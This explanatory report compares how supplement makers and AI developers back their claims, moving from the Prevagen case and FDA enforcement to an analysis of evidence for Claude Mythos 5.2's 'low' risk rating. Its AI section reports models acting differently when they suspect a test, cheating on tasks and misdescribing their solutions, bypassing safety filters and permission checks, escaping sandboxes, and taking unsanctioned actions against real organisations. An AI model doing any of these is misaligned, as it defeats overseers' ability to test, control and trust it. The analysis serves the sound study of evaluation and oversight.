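The lawsuit challenged eight of Quincy's claims. Quincy said that Prevagen improves memory, does so within 90 days, reduces memory problems associated with aging, and provides other cognitive benefits. It also said that Prevagen was "clinically shown" to do each of these four things. In March 2024 a jury found that Quincy lacked reliable evidence for all eight claims, and that all eight had a tendency to deceive.

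However, the jury found only the two statements about aging material, meaning likely to affect a reasonable consumer's choice. This is hard to make sense of, because most people who buy a memory pill would care whether it "improves memory".

On November 18, 2024, Stanton banned all eight statements, and in December he clarified that the ban applied nationwide. Judges can forbid conduct related to a violation to keep a company from repeating it in slightly different words, which lawyers call "fencing in". Stanton noted in the Southern District of New York's *Order* that Quincy had kept using the statements after the trial. But he refused New York's request for penalties and profits, partly because of "evidence that the defendants intended no harm".

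Quincy sold roughly $400 million worth of Prevagen in the seven years and ten months between the lawsuit and the first order. This is an estimate, because no public figure covers exactly those years. Net US sales were $165 million from 2007 to mid-2015, according to Natural Products Insider's *Quincy Bioscience wins and loses in jury trial over memory supplement Prevagen*, and sales from 2011 to 2019 were more than $400 million, according to New York's brief. Sales from mid-2015 to the end of 2019 were therefore at least $235 million, or a little over $50 million a year. The estimate assumes that rate for the whole period.

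Quincy appealed, and New York cross-appealed over monetary relief. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and Quincy sold nearly a million bottles in New York between 2011 and 2019, for a little over $25 million. If every bottle counted as a violation, the maximum would be almost $5 billion, so any actual penalty would depend on what a judge considered proportionate.

At the hearing in February 2026, Quincy argued that the ban punished it for six statements on which the jury had acquitted it. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026) reports that the judges questioned whether "acquitted" was the right word, and that two of them were concerned that Stanton had explained so little about why he refused to award money. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

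The order led Quincy to remove the promise of better memory from the Prevagen website by December 12, 2024. The scientific case for the claims was always weak, yet Quincy kept making unsupported claims for almost eight years after the government sued. So far it has paid no government penalty, although it had legal costs and settled a customer class action in 2020.

Settlements can be quicker. In July 2026 the FTC finalised an order requiring TruHeight, which sold supplements with promises to make children and teenagers taller, to pay $750,000 (Stern, 2026, *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims*). Private lawsuits can cost a company far more, but litigation over joint-health claims for the drink Joint Juice took 12 years, even longer than Prevagen's case, before ending in 2026 with about $90 million in settlements (Stern, 2026, *After 12 years, Joint Juice litigation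 ends with $90M in settlements*).

### Disclaimers instead of bans

In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the D.C. Circuit limited regulators' ability to avoid such delays by blocking doubtful claims before they appear. Two supplement sellers, Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, wanted to print health claims on labels, including that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers. The FDA refused because scientists did not broadly agree on the claims. The court held that the First Amendment does not let the agency ban a claim that is only potentially misleading if a disclaimer, such as a statement that the evidence is inconclusive, could fix the problem. It left room for a ban when the evidence against a claim outweighs the evidence for it, or when the agency can show that a disclaimer would not work.

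The ruling is appealing when the evidence is promising but incomplete, because buyers can weigh that evidence themselves. It would have been less useful for Prevagen. An honest disclaimer would have been something like "In our trial, people who took Prevagen did no better than people who took a placebo", and no company would want that on its box. Softer wording probably would not have corrected the impression that Prevagen works. In its 2022 guidance, the FTC warned that qualifiers such as "may" and "promising" are likely to be inadequate.

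Research on whether disclaimers work is mostly discouraging. The FDA researchers Brenda Derby and Alan Levy tested several wordings in 2005 and found that people had trouble telling from them whether the evidence was strong or weak. In a experiment reported in 2007 by the psychologists Tonya Dodge and Annette Kaufman, the standard supplement disclaimer did little to change how safe or effective people thought a product was. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research in 2015 and gave their conclusion in the title, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*. These experiments are an imperfect guide to how people shop, but a hurried customer seems even less likely than a study participant to read the small print.

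However clearly it is printed, the standard disclaimer states only that the FDA has not evaluated a claim, not whether good evidence supports it. The same disclaimer belongs on calcium that "builds strong bones" and on Prevagen, so even a careful reader cannot use it to tell which claim is well supported.

Relaxing the FDA's rule on where the disclaimer must appear would not change this. In the FDA's December 2025 letter, Diamantas wrote that the agency would likely propose the change unless its review raised significant concerns. Companies would still have to link the disclaimer to each claim, usually with an asterisk.

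The industry wanted the change partly because private lawyers had been suing companies over where the disclaimer appeared. In November 2025, the trade group leader Daniel Fabricant urged the FDA to make a public statement that would encourage judges to pause those cases, NutraIngredients reported.

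## Claude Mythos 5.2: what evidence supports a claim of safety or alignment

Prevagen's maker needed evidence about memory, which researchers know how to test, but no standard trial exists for whether an AI model is safe or aligned.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is a useful case because Anthropic published a lot of evidence about it. The company released the model on November 9, 2026, in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

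### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating because of the year's cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). So Anthropic had not anticipated what its models did in the tests where those incidents occurred, which is a reason for some caution about the new rating.

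Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the case for "low" as a series of claims about Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The main ones are:

- The models probably cannot do much harm without monitoring catching it.
- The misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to cause much harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed, and that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
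- Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is a greater possibility, but the expected harm is low.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 updates this argument instead of starting again.

Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says each line of evidence alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four are independent. If each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of their starting value, four independent lines would cut them to one eighty-first. But if all four missed the same problems, the odds would fall only to about a third. The real figure is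 probably in between, since a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could distort both the current tests and much of the experience with earlier models.

Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations and warns that models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. The warning about covert action has since become more pressing. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), Anthropic reported "stronger covert capabilities than prior Claude models" on several tests. The company argued that the model's absolute performance was still low enough for monitoring to work. That may be right, but the rating stayed the same even though part of the evidence for it had weakened.

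The final judgement is also hard to check, because someone who disagrees with it cannot point to a number that would have changed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating. But *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a great deal of data and then makes a judgement call.

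### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic runs most of its tests itself, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. The tests include an automated audit, in which other AI models put Claude through simulated situations and score what it does. Anthropic also monitors how the model behaves when its own staff use it, looks for cheating during training, and examines the model's internal activity.

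The card for Mythos 5.2 also covers escapes from sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, according to Mowshowitz.

Tests like the audit are better at ranking models than at measuring risk. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

A model could do better than its predecessor in the audit without anyone knowing how often it would cause serious harm in ordinary use. The testers choose the simulated situations, and nobody knows how often similar ones arise in practice.

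Even a comparison between a model and its predecessor depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls the newer model safer, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

Anthropic publishes results that hurt its case. Besides the slight decline from Opus 5, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Quincy, by contrast, left the placebo group off Prevagen's packaging. Publishing bad results makes it less likely that Anthropic picked only the good ones, though it does not make the tests valid.

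### How many clean tests are enough

The failures that matter most for a "low" rating are rare, and a test can easily miss them. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* is above about 0.3%. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 such tests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%, but a model that fails 3,000 times in a million uses could still have passed.

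If a system passes all *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A tester would therefore have to carry 300 weapons through a scanner, and have it catch every one, to show that it misses fewer than one in a hundred.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
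|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. A developer may also have other reasons to expect a low rate, such as knowledge of how it trained the model. If its safety claim relies on those reasons, the developer should have to defend them.

Repeating a test adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. A developer that runs 25 scenarios 400 times each has 10,000 runs but has tested only 25 kinds of situation. Even if the model passed every run, it could still fail in about 11% of the situations it might meet.

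The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If a monitor catches only 80% of them, the bound for 1,000 apparently clean tests rises from 3,000 failures in a million to 3,750. Anthropic's July search for break-ins missed a fourth incident because it left out some test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the incident in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search, although it relies on one Claude model to recognise the misconduct of others.

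### When the model recognises the test

The arithmetic above works only if the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. Anthropic gave a reason to doubt this in its release notes, quoted by Slashdot. It wrote that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 say they suspect a test more often than its other recent models do, which makes it harder to judge how they will behave in real use.

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 900 of them. In the worst case, its behaviour under suspicion reveals nothing about its behaviour otherwise. Only the other 100 tests would then count, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 3%. A model that suspects a test may still act as it otherwise would, but the tests alone cannot show that it does.

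Anthropic also measures whether the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. In its automated audit, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows only that 43% of the results may be distorted cannot correct for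 the distortion.

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and there is some evidence of this in Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative.

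*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compared how agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar moments in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a correct description had the opposite effect from an incorrect one.

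These findings are compatible, since the line that peralice added also revealed what the test was measuring. A model that misidentifies a test's purpose may break a rule because it treats getting past obstacles as the task. The tests would then make the model look less safe than it is. Such errors are also dangerous, because a model can mistake the real world for a test, as Claude did when it broke into real systems that it treated as part of an exercise.

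A better score on a newer model is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a developer gives an old and a new model the same chance to attack a computer system, and the new one attacks less often but says more often that it is being tested. It may have better values, be better at spotting tests, or both.

Evidence from real use avoids part of this difficulty because it comes from real tasks, unlike most tests. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That could still be up to 100 in a million, and it includes only the cases the monitoring caught. Staff are also not typical customers. Hsu and Arnesen wrote that OpenAI was starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which seems like the right response.

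### What outside testers could see

Outside testing can correct for a developer's bias, but the reader has to know what the outsiders tested and what they could see.

METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that covered the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) had API access and some information from Anthropic, and concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten business days of access.

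None of this is an independent assessment of alignment. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment. Someone who sees METR's name in a system card could easily miss this.

METR separately reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment, but only the August version, which came before Mythos 5.2. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because readers see only the reviews that a company chose not to block. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic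 has announced better access for independent evaluators.

The most uncomfortable evidence comes from a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could be anywhere from about one in nine to one in three. The result can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use or for Mythos 5.2, but it does show a serious problem in a model whose risk Anthropic had rated as very low.

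Outsiders can also compare models on the same tasks without special access. On a benchmark that peralice and colleagues are developing, which uses tasks that tempt a model to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, mostly on two tasks. Opus 5.5 had the next-lowest rate, about three times as high. But some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss because the model misdescribed its own solutions, and peralice at first suspected that the grader had wrongly flagged those runs. Cheating on a task is also very different from causing a catastrophe, so a low rate supports Anthropic's rating only indirectly.

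### Safetywashing

A model can also score better on a safety test because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined the results of standard knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score for each of dozens of models, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher safety score, and advertise progress on safety without having done any safety work, a practice Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

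Such a benchmark still has some value despite the correlation, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the reason. But the score is weak evidence of whether the model would lie when it knows the truth, or misuse the abilities it has gained. Some measures did not improve with capability, and more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

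Researchers have since designed tests that better separate honesty from capability. In 2025 Ren and colleagues published MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Anthropic now includes MASK in its system cards. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Mythos 5, though it was more capable on most tests. A test of general knowledge would be unlikely to have shown that decline in honesty.

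Evaluation awareness may again cause safety scores to rise with capability, even though the tests measure the right behaviour. This will happen if more capable models are better at recognising tests and behave better when they do. The share of Anthropic's audit transcripts with high awareness scores has risen from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. The increase is concerning, although it covers only a few models from one company.

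### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, also prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue over violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each.

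The law exempts a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believes its model is safe but has hardly tested it should not qualify, because its belief is not reasonable. A company that hides a failed test should not qualify either, because it is not acting in good faith.

The rule covers statements like Anthropic's "low" risk rating, but on the published evidence the exception would very probably protect this one. The company ran many tests, reported bad results and described the main weaknesses. Even a later disaster would not prove the rating false, because a low risk is not zero risk.

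In one respect, the FTC's substantiation rule is stricter than SB 53's ban on false statements, because good faith is no defence to an unsupported claim. The FTC rule also applies to claims of every kind, while SB 53's ban covers only catastrophic risk and would not apply to a false promise that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

The exception is sensible in a field where honest experts are often wrong. Without it, a cautious lawyer would tell developers to publish as little as possible. But the rule still encourages vague claims. An auditor could disprove "We found no failures in 1,000 tests" much more easily than a risk rating of "low", so a developer worried about liability has a reason to publish the rating and leave out the numbers. A law could remove that incentive by requiring developers who publish a risk rating to include the number of tests, the failures they found, and how often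 the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

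## Hidden drugs in supplements: what warning letters and recalls achieve

California's penalty for false statements about AI risk will deter developers only if they expect the state to impose it. The FDA's experience with supplements that secretly contain medicines shows how sellers behave after a regulator catches them.

Cases involving hidden drugs ought to be easy for the FDA. A capsule that contains the active ingredient of Viagra is legally an unapproved drug, so the agency does not have to show that it hurt anyone, whereas with ephedra it had to prove that a legal ingredient was dangerous.

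### What the FDA found

Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, counted 776 supplements in which the FDA had found unapproved drugs from 2007 through 2016. The labels of 757 did not list the drug. The count includes 28 products more than once because the FDA found unapproved drugs in them again at least six months later.

| Marketed for | Products | Most common hidden drug | Share containing it |
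|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual enhancement | 353 | Sildenafil (the drug in Viagra) or a close chemical relative | 81% |
| Weight loss | 317 | Sibutramine, a diet drug that left the US market in 2010 because of heart risks | 85% |
| Muscle building | 92 | Steroids or similar substances | 89% |
| Other uses, mostly joint or muscle pain | 14 | Diclofenac, a prescription painkiller | 50% |

Sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, can lower blood pressure to dangerous levels in men who take nitrate medicines. Doctors tell these men to avoid Viagra, so some may buy a "natural" pill instead. One product in five contained more than one drug, and two contained six.

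These figures do not show how common hidden drugs are. The FDA looks for them where it expects to find them, and it cannot test all of the more than 85,000 supplements on the US market, according to Science News' *Hundreds of dietary supplements are tainted with potentially harmful drugs*.

Companies voluntarily recalled 360 of the 776 products, or 46%. For another 342, or 44%, the FDA only published a notice in which it told consumers not to use the product. These notices became more common over time and accounted for more than 80% of products in 2015 and 2016. One reason is that the FDA often had no company to ask for a recall. From 2012 through 2016, it named no company in its warnings for 69% of the products.

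A notice protects only the people who see it. The FDA's email list about tainted supplements had 58,633 subscribers in July 2012, according to GAO, while more than half of American adults take supplements.

In 2026, companies were still recalling supplements that contained hidden drugs. In September a Florida company recalled X10, a sexual enhancement product containing undeclared sildenafil and tadalafil, the drug in Cialis (FDA, *A&P Creations LLC Issues Nationwide Recall of X10 Natural Enhancement Supplement*, 2026). *Two sexual enhancement supplements sold at Walmart and Amazon recalled* (Miller, 2026) reported on the recalls of X10 and a second product, biQ-FEL. In October a Minnesota company recalled Ultimate Forza capsules, which contained the same two drugs and an antidepressant that the FDA has never approved (FDA, *Tonight We Ride, LLC Issues Voluntary Recall of Ultimate Forza Male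 Supplement*, 2026).

### Buying the products again

Pieter Cohen, a doctor at Harvard Medical School, has repeatedly checked what happens next by buying the products and testing them.

For a study published in 2014, researchers started with 274 supplements recalled between 2009 and 2012, according to GBH's *Banned drugs still turning up in weight loss supplements* (2014). In the summer of 2013, an average of almost three years after the recalls, they bought 27 that were still on sale online under the same name and from the same company. Eighteen of the 27 still contained a hidden drug, and most of those contained the same one the FDA had found, according to Long's *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements* (2014).

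Sports products were the most likely to still be adulterated, at 11 of 13. Tucker and colleagues found that the FDA reported almost no tainted muscle-building products after 2010, but such products were still on sale.

The researchers could not tell whether every tainted bottle had left the factory after the recall. But so much time had passed that old stock is unlikely to explain most of them, and a company that still sells recalled stock has not carried out its recall.

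Steve Mister, who led the Council for Responsible Nutrition, replied that the recalls had succeeded 93% of the time, since the researchers had found only 18 tainted products out of 274. The arithmetic is right, but 93% is better read as an upper limit because it counts every product the researchers did not buy as a success. Some companies may have sold the same capsules under a new name, and some products would have disappeared even without a recall.

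Warning letters seem to work less well. In January 2022 Cohen's team searched for 31 products whose makers had received letters between 2015 and 2019 about three illegal stimulants. Carome (2022), in *Outrage of the Month*, reports that the makers had recalled only one of the 31. Nine were still on sale an average of six years after the letters, and five of those contained at least one illegal stimulant. According to Long (2022), in *Research*, one contained 145.5 milligrams per serving of a stimulant that a German medicine had used in doses of 33 milligrams or less.

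In the warning-letter study, 16% of the products were still on sale with an illegal drug in them, compared with 7% in the recall study. This is only weak evidence that recalls work better. Companies that agree to a recall are probably more cooperative to begin with, and the two studies covered different drugs and searched in different ways. Neither study had a comparison group of illegal products that the FDA had left alone, so nobody knows how many of the 22 missing products disappeared because of the letters.

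Public notices about particular ingredients were no more effective. In 2017 Cohen's team bought 12 supplements and tested them for four stimulants that the FDA had warned consumers about. Nine of the supplements contained at least one of the four.

Recalls should be easier for some AI products. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once, whereas a supplement company has to get bottles back from shops and customers. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

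### From warning letters to prosecution

The FDA can formally notify a company of a violation in an untitled letter or a more severe warning letter (Reed Smith, *FDA inspections in 2025*, 2025). A warning letter gives the company 15 days to explain how it will fix the problem, but imposes no fine. The next step is a recall, which is usually voluntary, although the FDA has been able to order one since 2011. For stronger measures, the government goes to court. It can seek permission to seize the goods or an injunction that forbids the company to make or sell them. It can also prosecute, which can lead to fines and prison.

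GAO counted how often the FDA used each tool against supplements in the 2000s.

| Tool | Cases | Period (fiscal years) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 293 | 2002–2007 | 49 |
| Recall over a serious health concern | at least 45 | 2003–2008 | 7.5 |
| Seizure | 27 | 2002–July 2008 | 4 |
| Injunction | 6 | 2002–July 2008 | 1 |
| Criminal charges or conviction | 19 | 2002–July 2008 | 3 |

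Nineteen of the seizures and all six injunctions concerned products that companies had promoted as treatments for disease. That leaves eight seizures in almost seven years for all other products, although some of the 19 products may also have contained hidden drugs.

The agency later became more active. In 2011 it sent 89 warning letters about supplements, and companies carried out 30 safety-related recalls. In November 2015 the Justice Department and other agencies announced 40 criminal and civil actions from the previous year (Pink Sheet, *Tracking Federal Agencies' Enforcement In Supplement Space*). The main one was an indictment of USPlabs, the maker of OxyElite Pro.

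Court action takes more work than a letter but can achieve much more. A single injunction in 2012 stopped one manufacturer from making and distributing more than 400 products. USPlabs had also resisted a warning letter about the stimulant DMAA. Fourteen months after sending it, the FDA detained the company's products, barring anyone from moving them. USPlabs and the retailer GNC could have appealed but gave in, Natural Products Insider reported. The FDA said it had needed the 14 months to study the company's response.

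Even a warning letter can take months to send. FDA inspectors finished a visit to a Minnesota supplement maker on January 13, 2025, and the agency sent its warning on September 10, according to FDA's *Eniva USA, Inc* (2025).

Warning letters are weak mostly because ignoring them can be profitable. Suppose a company earns $500,000 a year from a spiked diet pill and faces a 5% chance each year of a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty is $250,000 a year, so a company that cares only about money will keep selling. A warning letter changes this only if it makes the penalty much more likely. Commenting on the 2022 study, the Council for Responsible Nutrition similarly said that "bad actors" do not see letters alone as a sufficient threat.

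Prosecutions may also become rarer. A person can commit a misdemeanour under the food and drug law without intending to break the law. Ropes & Gray's *FDA enforcement review* (2026) warns that a 2025 executive order on regulatory crimes could significantly reduce such prosecutions. The law firm expects the government to rely more on seizures, injunctions and other civil cases, so the overall effect on supplement companies is uncertain.

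### Power, money or will

Those who consider enforcement weak disagree about why. Cohen thinks the FDA already has the powers it needs but does not use them. Daniel Fabricant, a former head of the FDA's supplement division who now leads a trade group, agrees, and calls companies that ignore warning letters "low-hanging fruit". FDA officials have asked Congress for clearer authority over products that look like supplements but do not meet the legal definition, because determining such a product's legal status can take a long time.

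For the products in the 2022 study, Cohen and Fabricant have the better argument. The FDA had already told the companies that they were breaking the law, and four of the nine labels listed an illegal ingredient, so FDA staff could have found those four products by reading the labels.

The FDA has a better excuse when it does not know who the seller is. Its spokeswoman Siobhan DeLancey said in 2014 that many sellers work from home, distribute through small shops and by mail, and disguise their shipments as other goods. Large AI developers are much easier to find, though someone selling a small app built on another company's model might not be.

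Funding matters in both situations. The FDA expected to spend $18.9 million on all its supplement work in fiscal 2012. That is about 54 cents for every $1,000 of sales, based on Tucker and colleagues' later figure of $35 billion for the size of the industry. In *Pink Sheet's In Largest FDA Reorg, More Help Available*, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, describes "a little tiny workforce" for "a huge industry".

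The FDA has since shrunk, losing 3,859 employees in 2025 and another 473 by mid-February 2026, which left 16,602, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety 'brain drain'* (2026). These figures are for the whole agency and do not show how many employees worked on supplements. Staffing was already a problem before the cuts, and GAO's *FDA* (2026) links it to deficiencies in the agency's oversight of food and drugs.

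The FDA inspected 800 supplement factories in fiscal 2025 and cited nearly half for breaking manufacturing rules, including 72.5% of the 80 factories outside the United States. These figures come from *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026), an announcement by ConsumerLab.com, which sells supplement test results and obtained the data through a public records request. The citations are preliminary, and common ones in the past were for missing specifications and incomplete batch records, so a citation does not necessarily mean that a factory's pills are dangerous.

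Inspectors also rarely go back to check on companies. From 2008 through 2011, only 8% of supplement inspections were follow-ups to an earlier action such as a warning letter or recall. Inspectors can miss the worst companies because the FDA has no complete list of products and companies don't always register. When the health department's inspector general examined 79 supplement companies in 2012, 22 had not registered as the law required.

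The HHS inspector general is auditing the FDA's oversight of supplements but has not published any results. *Audit of the Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Dietary Supplements* (HHS OIG, 2025) describes two phases. Auditors will first count how many factories are registered, how many are due for inspection and how many have been inspected. They will then check whether the FDA followed federal requirements at selected factories. The audit was expected to finish in fiscal 2027 but is now expected in fiscal 2028. Neither phase is designed to show whether illegal products leave the market, so studies like Cohen's will still be needed.

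### New York's DNA tests

An agency willing to act also needs a valid test. In February 2015, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, told GNC, Target, Walgreens and Walmart to stop selling certain store-brand herbal supplements, including ginkgo, St. John's wort and echinacea. His office had paid for DNA tests, and only 21% of the results showed DNA from the plant named on the label. Some samples contained DNA from other plants, such as rice and wheat, and many contained no identifiable plant DNA.

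The tests used DNA barcoding, which compares a short stretch of DNA with a library of known species. The method works well on fresh leaves and often on ground herbs. But many supplements contain extracts, which manufacturers make by soaking a plant in a solvent such as alcohol, then filtering and drying the liquid. Those steps can remove or destroy the DNA while keeping the compounds buyers want.

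If 90 of 100 extracts are genuine and readable DNA survives in a fifth of those, the DNA test would fail 72 genuine products along with the 10 fakes, so only about one failure in eight would be a fake. The test can also exaggerate contamination. The laboratory copies the DNA many times before reading it, so a trace of rice dust might show up as clearly as a main ingredient.

Schneiderman's suspicions had some basis. A capsule of dried, ground herb should usually contain that herb's DNA, and undeclared wheat matters to people who are allergic to it. But for extracts, chemical tests that identify and measure a plant's characteristic compounds would have provided much better evidence. GNC settled in March 2015 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to use DNA barcoding on its plants before extraction, when the method is more reliable. A regulator that used an unsuitable benchmark to challenge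 an AI safety claim would similarly let the developer defend itself by criticising the test.

### What a seal certifies

Buyers who do not want to rely on the FDA can look for a seal from a private organisation. According to *Clinical Implications of Herbal Supplements in Conventional Medical Practice*, U.S. Pharmacopeia (USP), NSF International and ConsumerLab.com let manufacturers display a seal if their products pass tests.

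The "USP Verified" mark means a supplement contains the listed ingredients in the stated amounts, stays within limits for certain contaminants, and breaks down properly in the body. USP, a nonprofit that sets quality standards for medicines, also audits the factory and later tests products bought from shops. These checks are useful because ConsumerLab.com finds that about one in five of the supplements it tests fails its quality standards, even though it focuses on popular brands.

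The mark does not mean that the product works. A memory pill could contain exactly what its label lists and do nothing for memory. USP rejects some ingredients with known safety problems, but it does not run trials to test whether a supplement is safe over years of use or when taken with medicines.

Laboratories can also miss drugs they are not looking for. Cohen's team acknowledged that its 2014 tests might have missed new versions of known drugs. NSF's separate programme for athletes screens for many substances banned in sport, so it is more relevant to hidden stimulants and steroids than an ordinary check for lead or bacteria.

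Certification seals are least effective against the worst sellers, because a company that puts sildenafil in its capsules will not volunteer for testing. Many honest companies do not apply either, because certification costs money, so shoppers can learn very little from a missing seal.

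## Cases against AI sellers over accuracy and safety claims

Few shoppers would recognise a seal on an AI product, so the main outside check on sellers' claims is government lawyers asking for evidence. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the FTC and the Texas attorney general settled at least five cases about how well an AI product worked. The FTC relied on the substantiation rule it had used against Prevagen, and Texas relied on its law against deceptive trade practices. No court tested the government's evidence because these cases settled.

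### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sold its Express scanners to schools as a high-tech alternative to metal detectors. It claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless things in pockets and bags, and cut labour costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that more than 800 schools in 40 states had them, and schools made up half of Evolv's business.

In October 2022, an Evolv Express scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, and someone then stabbed a student with it. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would stop about 500 of them every morning over laptops, binders and water bottles. At some sensitivity setting, Evolv could have kept either its promise to catch weapons or its promise to let people walk through undisturbed, but it had promised both at once. In its complaint,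 quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metal.

Evolv also advertised a test by a sports security centre as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2, but the public knows about that arrangement and can take it into account.

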